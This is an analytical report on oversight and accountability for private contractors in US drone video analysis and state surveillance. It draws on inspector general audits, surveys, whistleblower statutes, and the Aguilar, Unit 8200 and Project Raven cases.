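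The contract provides a second line of control. Only the contracting officer can change its terms or commit the government's money, and this officer may work hundreds of miles from the analysts. The officer therefore appoints a representative in or near the unit to check the work against a surveillance plan, which lists what to inspect and how. The representative reports problems to the officer.

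| After a wrong call | If an airman made it | If a contractor made it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct it during the mission | Shift leader | Shift leader |
| Take the analyst off the shift | Commander | Commander, who then needs the firm to send someone else |
| Retrain the analyst | The unit | Mostly the firm |
| Judge performance | Superiors rate the analyst | The contracting officer rates the firm |
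| Impose a penalty | Commander, or a court-martial for serious neglect | The firm can discipline her, and the government may be able to cut the firm's fee |
| Remove the analyst for good | The Air Force, after a formal process | The firm, sometimes on the government's instructions |

Charles Blanchard, a former Air Force lawyer, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that commanders feel they have authority over someone in uniform. He thought this feeling did more to limit the use of contractors than the "mushy" law on governmental functions. A commander can reprimand an airman, dock her pay or reduce her rank without a trial. Most honest mistakes probably lead to nothing worse than retraining, but the airman knows that the person directing her work can also punish her.

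The contract can also limit how the unit uses its contractors. MacAulay-Brown's 2011 agreement with Air Force Special Operations Command barred its staff from supervising military or civilian personnel. A year earlier, the primary screener for the Uruzgan mission, who worked under a different firm's contract, had overseen six enlisted analysts. A clause like MacAulay-Brown's would have prohibited that arrangement, but enforcing it would have required someone to check who was actually in charge on the night shift.

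### Rating the firm instead of the analyst

An airman's superiors evaluate her regularly, and the evaluations follow her from post to post. For contractor analysts, the contracting officer evaluates the firm, at least once a year. The five-step scale runs from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory", according to training slides from the Wisconsin Procurement Institute (2026), which advises businesses on government contracts. Officials are supposed to consult these ratings when they choose between bidders. A contractor analyst who keeps mistaking tools for rifles may lower her firm's rating, but the system doesn't rate her individually.

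An analyst may keep her position even if her firm loses the contract, since analysts often move to the firm that takes over. After Zel took over the special operations work in 2015, MacAulay-Brown kept supplying some of the specialists as a subcontractor. The government rates only the main contractor, although an evaluator may mention a subcontractor that does a critical part of the work or at least a quarter of it. A firm that loses a contract can therefore keep some of its analysts on the job but no longer receive ratings for them.

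Jerome Traughber, who once managed the Air Force's purchases of airborne surveillance, had more confidence in the system. He told the Bureau that officials examined performance closely, built incentive fees into contracts and replaced a firm that performed poorly "very quickly". But he acknowledged that during the surge in Afghanistan, contracting officers and their counterparts in military units were overwhelmed by the thousands of contracts they had to oversee.

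Daniel Gordon, a former head of federal procurement policy, was more critical. He said officials avoided giving bad ratings because firms might sue, so almost every firm got an acceptable one and the system became "completely meaningless". That is probably too strong. SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA*, a post on a legal blog for contractors, says that ratings can decide whether a firm wins a contract. Bad ratings may be both rare and seriously damaging, which would explain why firms fight them.

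The House and Senate drafts of the 2026 defence act would have dropped positive and neutral assessments and scored only specific failures. The final act left this out, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The change would have made it harder to hide a poor record behind bland praise. However, an official afraid to give a mediocre rating may be even more reluctant to record a failure. In video analysis, officials may also never discover a wrong call unless someone investigates the strike.

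Military performance ratings are prone to inflation too. The Air Force redesigned its enlisted evaluations in the mid-2010s after top marks had become routine. But a commander who works beside an airman can tell whether she is careful without relying on her written record.

### Linguists in the Middle East

There appears to be no public audit of a contract for drone video analysts. The closest substitute is an audit of contract linguists working for an Army intelligence command, by the Pentagon's internal watchdog (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024). It covered three orders, worth up to $1.5 billion, for 771 linguists in total, some of whom could be assigned to intelligence operations. Military units directed the linguists' daily work, while representatives in Virginia, with alternates in Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq, judged how well the firms performed.

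The representatives and their alternates had to give the contracting officers 72 monthly reports between March 2021 and February 2022. They completed 16, partly completed 30 and did not complete the other 26. They preferred to give feedback orally and thought the reports duplicated the slides they showed at meetings. The head of the contracting branch regarded the surveillance plan's reporting requirements as suggestions.

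The annual evaluations were late too, one of them by 1,443 days (almost four years). The branch had been waiting for the Pentagon to provide a rating system for its classified network, and eventually built its own. By the time officials evaluated one firm's work in 2018 and 2019, they could not find anyone to describe it, so they filed two evaluations with no assessment of performance. The firm also argued that it deserved "very good" instead of "satisfactory", but officials kept the lower rating because they had no evidence that it had done better or worse. Gordon blamed fear of lawsuits for meaningless ratings, but poor record-keeping was enough to cause them here.

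Officials kept good track of the proportion of linguist posts that the firms had filled, against a target of 98%. Filled posts are much easier to measure than the accuracy of a translation. A firm supplying video screeners could meet the same target even if its analysts misread the video.

The most worrying finding concerned security allegations against three linguists. Members of the military reported each allegation in writing, as required, but the representatives never passed the reports to the contracting officer. One representative first saw a report when the auditors supplied it, more than a year after the unit had written it. In another case, almost four years passed before a representative asked for a counterintelligence review. The people who saw the problem worked in a different organisation from those who could act on it, and for long periods nobody passed the information on.

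The Army corrected some of these problems during the audit. It now requires a written monthly report on each firm's performance and an evaluation within four months of the end of each contract period.

### Audits of staffing and invoices

Supervision was weak on other contracts besides the linguist one. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary Report* (2025) reviewed 16 audits and evaluations since late 2020 and found recurring problems, including incomplete files, inadequate plans for monitoring contractors' work, and officials without the right training. Of the 140 recommendations in those reports, 70 were still open. The inspectors were looking for recurring problems, so their summary doesn't show how common these are across all military contracts.

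An audit of the Pentagon's ENCORE III contract for computer services examined five large orders and found that the representatives lacked proper training and often experience, according to MeriTalk, a trade news site. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Contract Surveillance for Service Contracts* (2005) had already warned that weak oversight could lead the Pentagon to accept substandard work.

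A shortage of staff is part of the explanation. According to Briseño (2026), in *DOD Watchdog Finds Army's Ukraine Contracts Oversight Lax*, an inspector general's audit published in January 2026 found that inadequate staffing had impeded oversight of $4.5 billion in Army service contracts supporting Ukraine. By then the Pentagon had begun cutting its civilian workforce. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has assessed the cuts. Drawing on that assessment, Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Scrutinizes DoD Civilian Workforce Cuts* (2026) warns firms that delays and shortages of capacity may persist. If the cuts reduce the number of representatives, the remaining ones will have less time to ask units how their contractors are doing.

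Many audits check spending and would not detect a bad analyst. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025) explains that the agency checks whether firms' costs are allowable and reasonable. It can establish whether a firm charged correctly for a screener's 12-hour shift, but not whether the screener mistook a spade for a rifle. The agency also hires private accountants for some of this work, and GAO examined 10 of those orders, covering 57 audits. In a 2026 review of Navy support contracts, GAO analysed labour costs in 389 orders and looked at 10 of them more closely, but it was examining how the Navy awarded the work and managed rising pay rates.

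Even financial checks can fail when one office relies on another to do them. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Army paid at least 18 invoices for logistics in Haiti, worth $240.1 million, that a contracting officer had not reviewed. The officer had wrongly relied on the audit agency to review them.

### Paper trails and quick removals

Defenders of contracting can fairly reply that contracts leave records that military service does not. The inspectors could count the missing reports on linguists because the Army had put the requirement in writing. Reporters could trace the firms behind drone analysis because the government publishes its spending. Nobody outside the military has comparable information about how often airmen misread video.

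A contractor is also easier to remove. In October 2020 a counterintelligence agent reported allegations against one of the three linguists. Investigators could not corroborate them, and officials judged them too weak to justify removing the linguist. Almost 20 months later, on 1 June 2022, the auditors met those officials. That same day the representative told the firm to remove the linguist because of the same allegations, and the linguist was gone within 12 days. Discharging an airman would normally take longer and give her more chance to respond. But a commander can take an airman off the watch floor the same day, which matters most for the people under the drone.

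Removing a firm is harder when a unit depends on its analysts, and a replacement firm might hire many of the same people. A threat to dismiss one analyst is therefore more credible than a threat to dismiss her employer.

Supervision after a mistake is weaker for contractors than for the government's own analysts, mainly because the commander who sees the work can't discipline the contractor and the contracting officer rarely sees the work. The linguist audit is the best evidence for this, though the inspectors did not check whether the Army kept better records on its own linguists. A contracting officer's representative who sits with the unit, reports on time and speaks regularly to the shift leader could remove much of the difference.

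### What outsiders can see

Since 2008, US Central Command has published a quarterly count of the Pentagon's contractors in its region, which includes Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. The latest public figure, for early 2025, is about 20,356, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The count covers all contractors physically in the region, including support staff such as cooks, so it leaves out analysts who monitor Syria from Florida.

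A second source, the Pentagon's annual inventory of contracted services, covers more than one region. For the 2024 fiscal year, it recorded the equivalent of about 400,620 full-time workers, including subcontractors' staff, in four broad categories of service. Special Operations Command accounted for 4,062 of them. These totals may include analysts at Hurlburt Field, but the categories are too broad to identify them. The inventory also leaves out some agencies whose contractor numbers may be classified, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency.

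Anyone can request a contract under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold classified material and confidential commercial information. A firm can argue that releasing its prices or staffing plans would help competitors. Even so, the Bureau obtained a copy of MacAulay-Brown's contract that gave both the price and the number of analysts. The Act generally covers only government records, so a firm's file on an analyst it disciplined will usually stay private. Members of Congress can request classified briefings, but they must first know enough about a contract to ask.

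### Counting contractors by function

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require similar counts for Africa, Latin America and Europe, with figures for each country and an unclassified description of the work. These counts would include the contractors who fly surveillance aircraft and write target descriptions in Africa. But both this plan and Laura Dickinson's proposal to add drone contractors to Central Command's reports would miss the analysts in Florida, unless the Pentagon also counted people who support a region from elsewhere. The Pentagon has expanded its Central Command count before, adding contractors in Syria in 2018 and those in Israel by 2021, according to the Department of Defense's *Contractor Support of U.S. Operations in the USCENTCOM Area of Responsibility* (2021).

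A useful count would list screeners separately from other analysts, because screeners hold the most influential post, and would include matching figures for government staff. Central Command doesn't publish those staff figures even for its own region, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio between contractors and government staff that worries Dickinson. The extra cost should be modest, since firms already report their labour hours and staff numbers to the government each year.

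The military could reasonably withhold exact figures for a single unit on the grounds that they would reveal how much video it can analyse. That argument is weaker for a total for each command, published some months late. Central Command published its counts during much of the war in Afghanistan.

A more serious objection is that the numbers might not be very useful. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND described the data in the existing inventory as "unprocessed, retrospective" and mostly available elsewhere, and an advisory panel recommended repealing or changing the law that requires the inventory. From a headcount, Congress would learn how many contractors are watching video, but not whether anyone checks their work. The Pentagon could also publish the proportion of required performance reports that representatives complete for each type of service. That figure, which would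 have been 22% for the linguists, would reveal little to an enemy.

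## Are contractors less likely to refuse?

Contractors have weaker legal duties than officers and can resign, so in theory they should refuse more readily. No study appears to have compared how often the two groups refuse.

### What each side can lose

In peacetime, an officer who wilfully disobeys a superior commissioned officer's lawful command can be imprisoned for up to five years and dishonourably discharged, which usually takes away veterans' benefits. Most disputes probably end in a reprimand, a poor evaluation or a missed promotion instead. American service members normally have to serve 20 years to get a pension, so an analyst in her nineteenth year has much more to lose than one in her second. But an analyst normally keeps her salary and health care until the Air Force formally discharges her.

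A firm can often dismiss a contractor at once, but she may worry more about finding her next job. A reputation for being difficult could spread among the few firms that hire analysts. She also needs a security clearance, which the government grants but an employer must sponsor. Another firm can normally take over the sponsorship if she leaves quietly, but if the unit reports her as unreliable, she may lose the clearance and be unable to work in the field.

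John, the contract analyst at Hurlburt Field, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that contractors were less invested in their unit than airmen and that their motives were "more selfish". He said that knowing "you can get fired" helped to motivate them. But he also tried to be cautious, because he didn't want to kill an innocent person by mistake. Selfishness could make contractors less likely to refuse, because they don't want to risk their salary by annoying the client, or more likely to, because their weaker attachment to the unit makes it easier to walk out.

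Pay affects that choice, because a worse-paid job is easier to give up. The president of Advanced Concepts Enterprises, which supplied analysts at Hurlburt Field, told the Bureau that imagery analysts' pay had fallen by 15 to 20% after budget caps took effect in 2013. One contractor complained that the cuts were driving away the good analysts.

Contractors and airmen may also be more alike than their terms of employment suggest. According to the Bureau, contractor imagery analysts are always former members of the military, so they learned to follow orders there, just as the airmen they work with did.

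### A rule for refusing, with invented numbers

A simple rule can combine these costs. A person refuses when:

moral cost of complying + expected punishment for complying > expected cost of refusing

Suppose an officer and a contractor are both told to help with a strike, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the target is a civilian. (All numbers here are invented.) Each would give up 40 months' pay to avoid helping to kill a civilian, so avoiding a 30% chance of doing so is worth 30% × 40 = 12 months' pay to each.

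The officer puts her expected punishment for complying at 2. The contractor puts hers at 1, because civilian courts rarely punish the kind of carelessness that a court-martial can. If the officer refuses, she expects to lose 10 from the setback to her career and sees a 10% chance of losing 80 in a court-martial, for an expected loss of 10 + 8 = 18. If the contractor refuses, she expects to lose 4 while she looks for work and sees a 25% chance of losing a clearance worth 20, for an expected loss of 4 + 5 = 9.

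| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, as above | 12 + 2 = 14 | 18 | Complies |
| Contractor, as above | 12 + 1 = 13 | 9 | Refuses |
| Officer whose lawyer supports her, cutting the chance of a court-martial to 1% | 14 | 10 + 0.8 = 10.8 | Refuses |
| Contractor who would lose 12 by losing the job, because no other job pays as well | 13 | 12 + 5 = 17 | Complies |
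| Contractor who feels half as responsible, because an officer makes the decision | 6 + 1 = 7 | 9 | Complies |

With the starting numbers, the contractor refuses if she thinks the chance of a civilian target is above 20%, because (9 − 1) ÷ 40 = 0.2. The officer refuses only above 40%, because (18 − 2) ÷ 40 = 0.4. They therefore behave differently only when their estimates are between 20% and 40%, where the contractor refuses and the officer complies.

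Employers can use pay to influence whether contractors refuse. In a lawsuit described in the Associated Press' *Yemeni lawmaker sues US military veterans, accusing them of attempting to kill* (2026), a Yemeni politician alleges that the United Arab Emirates paid an American firm $1.5 million a month plus bonuses for successful killings. The Emirates has denied targeting political opponents in Yemen. If a worker shares in such a bonus, refusing means losing that money as well as risking the job.

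The rule leaves out a good deal, including habit and loyalty to colleagues. It also applies only when people know there is a decision to make. The screener in the Uruzgan case did not know, and the strike took her by surprise. Few analysts have to choose only between complying and refusing. They can ask for another look, add the word "possible" to a report, or finish the shift and resign the next week, as some Americans did from Project Raven, a surveillance programme for the United Arab Emirates.

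Resigning is usually the easiest way out for a contractor, but once she leaves, she can no longer raise her doubts on the watch floor. If enough uneasy contractors leave, those who remain will be the most comfortable with the work. The military keeps service members who have doubts until their enlistments end, although they may say little about those doubts.

### What contractors say about themselves

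The most detailed survey of contractors' motives is *Attitudes, Values and Professional Self-Conceptions of Private Security Contractors in Iraq* (Franke and von Boemcken, 2011). The researchers asked several large firms, including Blackwater and DynCorp, to pass a questionnaire to their staff. The firms declined, so the researchers turned to an association of American police officers who had worked on contract in conflict zones. The association emailed the questionnaire to about 1,400 members in 2009, and 223 (16%) answered every question.

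Respondents ranked nine possible reasons for taking the work. About 75% included new challenges in their top three and 65% included helping others, but only 25% included earning more than in their last job. Another 44% ranked higher pay fourth to sixth, so it still mattered to most of them.

Other answers seem a little inflated, perhaps because people tend to agree with flattering statements about themselves. Every respondent agreed that integrity, honesty and fairness were key principles, and 96% saw the work as a calling to serve their country, although only 31% had put serving their country among their three main motives. The researchers warn that a person's self-image may not match his conduct in the field.

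The question closest to refusal produced much less agreement. Only 49.6% agreed that "one should take action only when it is morally right", and 32.4% disagreed. A contractor might disagree because he would do wrong when told to, or only because most daily tasks have no moral side. The question was one of six meant to measure Machiavellianism, a willingness to manipulate others and ignore conventional morality. The answers to the six were not very consistent with one another, so none of them deserves much weight. Across all six questions, the contractors scored about the same as soldiers in earlier studies.

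Training may matter as much as character, since people can't refuse an unlawful order if they don't recognise one. In the same survey, 22% of respondents disagreed that their firm had trained them properly in the applicable laws and local sensitivities.

The sample is a poor match for drone analysts. Three-quarters of respondents had worked as advisers or trainers, and under a third had done security work or fighting. *Guns for Hire* (2011), a journal article on more than 200 contractors with police backgrounds, appears to use the same survey, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

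Schaub and Franke's *Contractors as Military Professionals?* compares the 223 contractors with 160 officers attending courses at the Air Force's university. It is the closest thing to a side-by-side study, but it covers opinions about professional status, and neither group had to say what it would do with a troubling order. Sixty-two percent of the officers thought that using contractors in combat was incompatible with the military ethos, while only 27% of the contractors did. One officer wrote that he had seen too many contractors get away with killing or beating civilians. The groups also differ in rank, since the officers were mostly majors and above, while nearly all the contractors who had served in the military had been enlisted.

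In *Hired guns*, a RAND study, Cotton and colleagues (2010) surveyed American military and State Department personnel who had served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008. According to RAND testimony on the study, 249 members of the military and 892 State Department staff took part. RAND's *U.S. Control of Contractors in Iraq Is Vital* (2012) reports that 152 of the military respondents and 807 of the State Department respondents had dealt with armed contractors at least sometimes. According to the study's abstract, military respondents described some needlessly threatening or arrogant behaviour, but neither group thought contractors were "running wild".

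State Department staff may have been reluctant to criticise the people who guarded them. More importantly, an onlooker notices a guard who waves a rifle at a taxi but probably not one who quietly refuses to. The study is useful evidence against the caricature of contractors as lawless, but it provides little evidence about whether they refuse orders, and even less about analysts in Florida.

### Anthony Aguilar at the Gaza aid sites

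The best-known recent objector among contractors is Anthony Aguilar, a retired lieutenant colonel in the US Army's special forces who guarded food distribution sites in Gaza. He went there in May 2025 for UG Solutions, an American security firm. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, backed by the United States and Israel, had hired Safe Reach Solutions to run its four aid sites, and Safe Reach had hired UG Solutions to guard them.

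Aguilar told Human Rights Watch (*Gaza*, 2025) that he was in a control room with a senior Israeli commander, watching a distribution at Site 4. An adult had lifted three unarmed children onto a barrier to save them from the crush. The commander told Aguilar to order his contractors to shoot the children. When Aguilar refused, the commander said the Israelis would do it themselves. The children then climbed down, and nobody fired.

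Aguilar described the incident a little differently in an interview with Senator Chris Van Hollen. According to Middle East Eye's *Former Gaza contractor says Israeli soldiers were ready to shoot starving children*, the officer first told him to get the children down. Another contractor, who spoke Hebrew, then warned him that the officer had ordered snipers to shoot them, and Aguilar said he wouldn't allow it. In this version he mainly objected to what the Israelis were about to do, whereas in the first he refused an order to have children shot. The two may be partial accounts of the same argument, but the difference matters to anyone citing the case as an example of refusal.

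Aguilar says the chief operations officer of Safe Reach Solutions then took him outside and told him, "Never say no to the client". He had thought the client was the aid foundation, but the executive said it was the Israeli army. The companies have said they are independent of any government. If Aguilar's account is right, a firm that didn't employ him pressured him on behalf of an army he had no legal duty to obey.

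Aguilar's time in Gaza ended on 13 June. Schifrin and Warsi report in *U.S. whistleblower describes chaos and reckless force at Gaza aid sites* that a lawyer for UG Solutions said the firm had terminated his contract for poor performance, volatile conflicts with staff and erratic behaviour. Aguilar says he ended the contract himself. According to The Jerusalem Post, the foundation says he worked for 27 days, asked for his job back the day after his dismissal, and said as late as 4 July that he had applied again for work in Gaza. Aguilar replies that the possible new job was with a sister company.

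The two sides dispute much else. Aguilar says he saw UG Solutions guards fire at unarmed people, and the foundation says no UG Solutions guard shot any Gazan civilian. The Jewish Chronicle reported that the foundation accused him of falsifying documents, but he insists the memo in question is authentic. UG Solutions said he couldn't have seen Israeli forces over the high earth banks around the sites. Human Rights Watch found videos of contractors standing on those banks, and verified a video Aguilar filmed of an Israeli tank beside Site 4.

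That video makes his account of what he could see more credible, but his own word is still the only evidence that he refused in the control room. He apparently wanted to return, which is hard to reconcile with resigning in protest but doesn't show that the argument never happened. Neither side has said that the firm dismissed him for refusing, so his case can't show what a contractor risks by refusing.

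His case does show how little protection a contractor has while the facts are in dispute. UG Solutions could end his contract first and argue about the reasons later. But the power to dismiss contractors quickly can also restrain abuse. The foundation said UG Solutions had immediately dismissed another guard for cheering on Israeli gunfire.

Aguilar could also afford to lose the work more easily than many colleagues, since an officer who retires after 25 years normally has a pension. But other contractors spoke out too. Middle East Eye's *US contractor recounts gruesome details of Gaza aid delivery* describes a 25-year-old who told Israeli media that guards had fired into crowds. Contractors also gave material to the Associated Press. Its findings, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, included an internal report by Safe Reach Solutions that people were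 injured at 31% of distributions over two weeks in June. The firm said the injuries were not serious.

UG Solutions remained interested in Gaza after the allegations. Responsible Statecraft reported that it was preparing to staff up to 15 aid sites from that December. Isenberg (2026), in *US firm that secured aid sites talking with administration about new role*, reposted news that the company had sent proposals to the US-led Board of Peace.

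### The Unit 8200 letter

The closest military parallel to a drone analyst's refusal comes from Israel. On 12 September 2014, 43 reservists and former members of Unit 8200, the army's electronic surveillance unit, published a letter telling Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army and military intelligence that they would no longer take part in work against Palestinians. Ten of them were commissioned officers, according to the St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter*.

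They alleged that the unit's intelligence harmed innocent people and that Israel used it for political persecution and to recruit collaborators, according to DW's *Israeli elite unit soldiers condemn army abuses* (2014). None of them fired weapons in this work. A reserve captain told Army Radio that responsibility didn't rest only with the soldier who pulls the trigger, according to South Africa's Mail & Guardian. The last row of the table above describes the opposite reasoning, in which an analyst feels less responsible because someone else decides.

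The army replied that there was no room for refusal, promised serious disciplinary action and complained that the signatories had gone to the press before using its internal complaint system. The punishment was lighter than its reply suggested. JTA's *IDF dismisses reservist signers of refusal letter* (2015) reported that the army had released all 43 from further service, and The Forward's *Israel Unit Boots Veterans Who Refused To Spy on Palestinians* gave the same number. Ynet reported that only some of them had received dismissal letters. Ynet's version is plausible because the signatories included former members, some of whom may no longer have had reserve duty.

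Release from work they no longer wanted to do was hardly a severe penalty, but they couldn't have known in advance that it would be the only one. Waters (2019) writes in *An International Right to Privacy* that they faced threats of prosecution. Israeli soldiers had reason to take such threats seriously. In *I refuse to serve*, Bregman recalls emigrating to England as a reserve major because he expected prison for refusing to serve during the first Palestinian uprising.

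The signatories risked less by refusing than most military personnel would. Reservists have civilian careers, so dismissal doesn't take away their main income, and a group of 43 is harder to punish than one person. But a unit can continue the work if it can replace the people who object, and Waters found that the letter had seemingly changed nothing.

Comparing Aguilar with the reservists can't show which kind of employment makes people more willing to refuse, because outsiders know only about the cases that reached the press. A contractor who asks for a different shift leaves no public trace, and neither does an airman whose sergeant quietly gives her seat to someone else. People who complied despite their doubts are even harder to find.

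Training exercises could provide better evidence. The Air Force could give contractors and airmen the same simulated mission, with a doubtful instruction at the same point, and count how many in each group object. Both groups might object more often in an exercise than on a real shift, but comparing them would still be informative.

### Protection for people who report

American law protects people who report wrongdoing more clearly than it protects people who refuse to take part in it. The main statutes for service members, defence contractors and intelligence contractors compare as follows.

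| | Service members | Defence contractors | Contractors for intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Title 10, section 1034 | Title 10, section 4701 | Title 50, section 3234, plus section 3341 on clearances |
| Whom they may tell | Congress, inspectors general, their chain of command and certain others | Congress, inspectors general, the GAO, officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, courts, and managers at the firm who investigate misconduct | Mainly agency heads, inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees |
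| Does it expressly protect refusal? | No | No | No |
| Main remedy | The service can correct records and reverse a penalty | The Pentagon can order reinstatement, back pay and legal costs | The agency can reverse a penalty after an internal review |
| Can they sue for damages under it? | No | Yes, if the Pentagon denies relief or takes too long | No |

Defence contractors' employees have the best legal remedies against reprisals. The U.S. Code bars a firm from dismissing or demoting an employee for making a protected report. The employee complains first to the Pentagon's inspector general. If she gets no relief, she can sue the firm in federal court and ask for a jury, which a service member can't do. A similar law, first enacted as the U.S. Code's *Pilot program for enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure* (2013), covers employees of civilian agencies' contractors.

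The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* protects employees who report financial misconduct more clearly than those who report problems with targeting. It covers reports of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority and breaches of law connected with a defence contract, as well as substantial dangers to public health or safety. An analyst who reports that her firm bills for absent staff is clearly protected. It is less clear whether the law protects an analyst who reports that a crew ignored her warning about children, because she would have to connect the crew's conduct with the contract or persuade a court that foreign civilians count as the public.

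The list of recipients may also exclude the shift leader and the pilot, the most useful people to tell during a mission, because they may not count as officials who oversee the contract. The objection most likely to save someone's life may therefore not be a protected report. Interviews with journalists generally aren't protected either.

The gap in protection is larger for intelligence work. Section 4701 excludes elements of the intelligence community, which by law include the Air Force's intelligence elements. The separate statute for intelligence contractors names agencies such as the CIA and the National Security Agency, but not the Air Force. A contractor analysing drone video for an Air Force intelligence unit might therefore be covered by neither. She would still have some protection against losing her clearance in retaliation, but no right to sue over it.

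Aguilar probably had no claim under these laws. Speaking to Senator Van Hollen is the kind of disclosure they protect, but his employer was working for a private foundation. The US government announced its $30 million grant to the foundation on 26 June, nearly two weeks after he left.

There is little evidence that the protection against reprisal works. The Pentagon's inspector general publishes counts of reprisal complaints and has upheld only a small share of them. That could mean that the protection is weak or that many of the complaints are weak. The counts also don't show how many of the people who complained had refused an order, so they don't show whether either group can object safely.

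### Should the law protect refusal?

Civilian government employees already have some protection if they refuse an order that would make them break the law, although intelligence agencies are again mostly exempt. Congress has been trying to extend this protection to contractors. *Senate Report 118-202* describes a 2024 bill to do so. *Advocates Call for Increased Protections for Government Contractor Whistleblowers* (Schweller, 2025) reports that a coalition of whistleblower groups urged Congress to pass a new version in April 2025.

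The Senate unanimously approved its bill on 30 April 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Congress One Step Closer to Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*). The House unanimously passed its own version on 20 July, according to Whistleblower LLC, a law firm. Both chambers must agree on one text before it can become law. In November 2026 the U.S. Code still protected only disclosure.

The U.S. House of Representatives text (2026) would protect a contractor for refusing an order that "would require" her to violate a law, rule or regulation related to a contract. It would also cover former employees and individual contractors, which could help someone in Aguilar's position on a government contract. The Lobby News' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* says that the original Senate bill would also extend the protections to the intelligence community. If the final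 law clearly did that, it would close the gap for Air Force analysts.

The Senate bill's protection for refusal is narrower than its supporters suggest. Schweller describes it as covering contractors who refuse something they believe is illegal. For disclosures, the bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, requires only that a person "reasonably believes" the information is evidence of wrongdoing, but the clause on refusal has no such phrase. A judge might read one into it. Otherwise, an analyst who refuses would be protected only if they were right about the law, while one who complies and complains afterwards would need only a reasonable belief.

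Congress should add the missing words. An analyst sees a small part of an operation and has minutes to decide, so a rule that protects her only if she turns out to be correct gives her a reason to comply first. The change might lead some analysts to refuse lawful work by mistake, perhaps while soldiers are under attack. But a shift leader could still replace them at once, because the bill protects only their employment, and the firm could still dismiss an analyst for a refusal that no reasonable person would defend.

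Even with those words, the law wouldn't help an analyst who has no illegal order to refuse but thinks that a strike is based on a misreading of the video. She needs protection for saying so, which Congress could provide by treating a factual warning to the crew, the shift leader or a military lawyer as a protected disclosure. Firms would fairly object that they must be able to dismiss people whose warnings are always wrong, so the protection should cover honest warnings without excusing incompetence.

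Officials can also get round the ban on firms' reprisals. Section 4701 prohibits a firm from retaliating even at a Pentagon official's request, unless the official gives a binding instruction within his authority. The Army representative's instruction to remove a linguist concerned security, but a unit could get rid of an awkward analyst the same way, and her firm would have a defence. Whistleblower LLC says that the House bill broadens accountability for retaliation. The bill ought to cover such instructions, with an exception for documented security risks.

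Protecting people who refuse is harder in the military, where commanders rely on immediate obedience. A modest change would let an analyst ask a military lawyer for a quick ruling and stand aside while she waits, without penalty if the request was reasonable. Units could offer the same procedure to contractors. It would be impractical in the last seconds before an attack, but there would have been time for it before the attack in Uruzgan.

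## What happens when firms staff state surveillance?

Governments also hire private employees to watch people far from any battlefield. In Project Raven, a hacking programme for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), officials approved the targets and a firm's staff broke into the targets' phones and computers. In US immigration enforcement, contractors help find people, but government officers make the arrests. Comparing the two cases helps distinguish the problems of using a firm from the problems that come from the government that hires it.

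### Project Raven changes employer

Reuters first revealed Project Raven, according to Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*. The best evidence about the project is the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of September 2021 with three of its managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. All three had served in the US military, and they accepted under oath the account of their work attached to the agreement.

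The agreement uses code names for the firms. The State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) identifies them as CyberPoint, an American company, and DarkMatter, its Emirati competitor. The letter was part of a 2022 civil settlement with Baier that appeared in a court file the next year.

CyberPoint had worked for a UAE agency since about 2009. US export rules require Americans, even those working abroad, to get the State Department's approval to help a foreign government with this kind of intelligence equipment. CyberPoint had that approval under several conditions, one of which barred its employees from passing controlled information to third parties without the department's consent. Many members of its Raven Team had worked for US intelligence agencies.

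Between December 2015 and February 2016, the UAE moved the contract to DarkMatter. The new firm didn't have enough hacking expertise, so it offered CyberPoint's managers more money to join. Those who accepted kept working in the same building at the same terminals, but without American approval, because CyberPoint's licence did not cover them at another firm.

CyberPoint's staff and lawyers had told Baier, Adams and Gericke, orally and in writing, that they would need their own approval to do the same work for DarkMatter. The Justice Department found that they neither applied for approval nor obtained any legal advice that they did not need it.

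For about two months, employees of both firms worked side by side. CyberPoint repeatedly told its staff not to share controlled information with DarkMatter, but the three men kept using it for hacking operations. Some CyberPoint employees objected to handing the information over. The three men also recruited former colleagues, telling them that DarkMatter generally paid more and had a bigger budget for hacking.

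CyberPoint's warnings covered licences but not whether a particular person was a fair target. An employee who objected on legal grounds could cite a written rule, but one who was uneasy about spying on a dissident may have had nothing as clear to point to.

### From an approved target to a hacked phone

In DarkMatter's Raven program, a UAE government agency approved the targets, and Baier took orders from the agency and reported back to it. The firm's employees carried out the last step, breaking into the devices and copying what they found, whereas in an American drone strike contractors do not carry out the last step.

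According to the Justice Department, the group built its main tool, KARMA, from an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Baier bought the exploit from an American company in May 2016 for about $750,000. It was "zero-click," so it could open a phone without the owner tapping on anything. But it also made a notification appear on the phone, collected no data by itself and might let the target trace the sender. The group adapted it, added other malicious software and disguised where the attacks came from. The resulting system could copy emails, text messages and passwords.

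A software update weakened KARMA that September. In October, Baier paid over $1.3 million for a package containing a more advanced exploit. The new version succeeded in 90 to 95% of attempts until another update in August 2017. The group carried out thousands of operations with the two systems. It used stolen passwords to enter online accounts, some on servers in the United States. It also hacked targets' relatives, employees and associates to reach the targets.

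The men's sworn account describes the targets in general terms, as individuals, companies and governments. The claim that the targets included human rights activists, politicians and dissidents comes from the press. Packet Storm's *DOJ fines NSA hackers who assisted UAE in attacks on dissidents*, a short repost of a news story, repeats it. The claim is credible, but the court papers are much stronger evidence of the methods used than of who the victims were.

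The UAE government approved the targets and received the stolen data. It could judge an operation by the data the hackers obtained, but an agency that wants intelligence has little reason to reject a target because the justification is weak. No outside body appears to have reviewed the government's choices.

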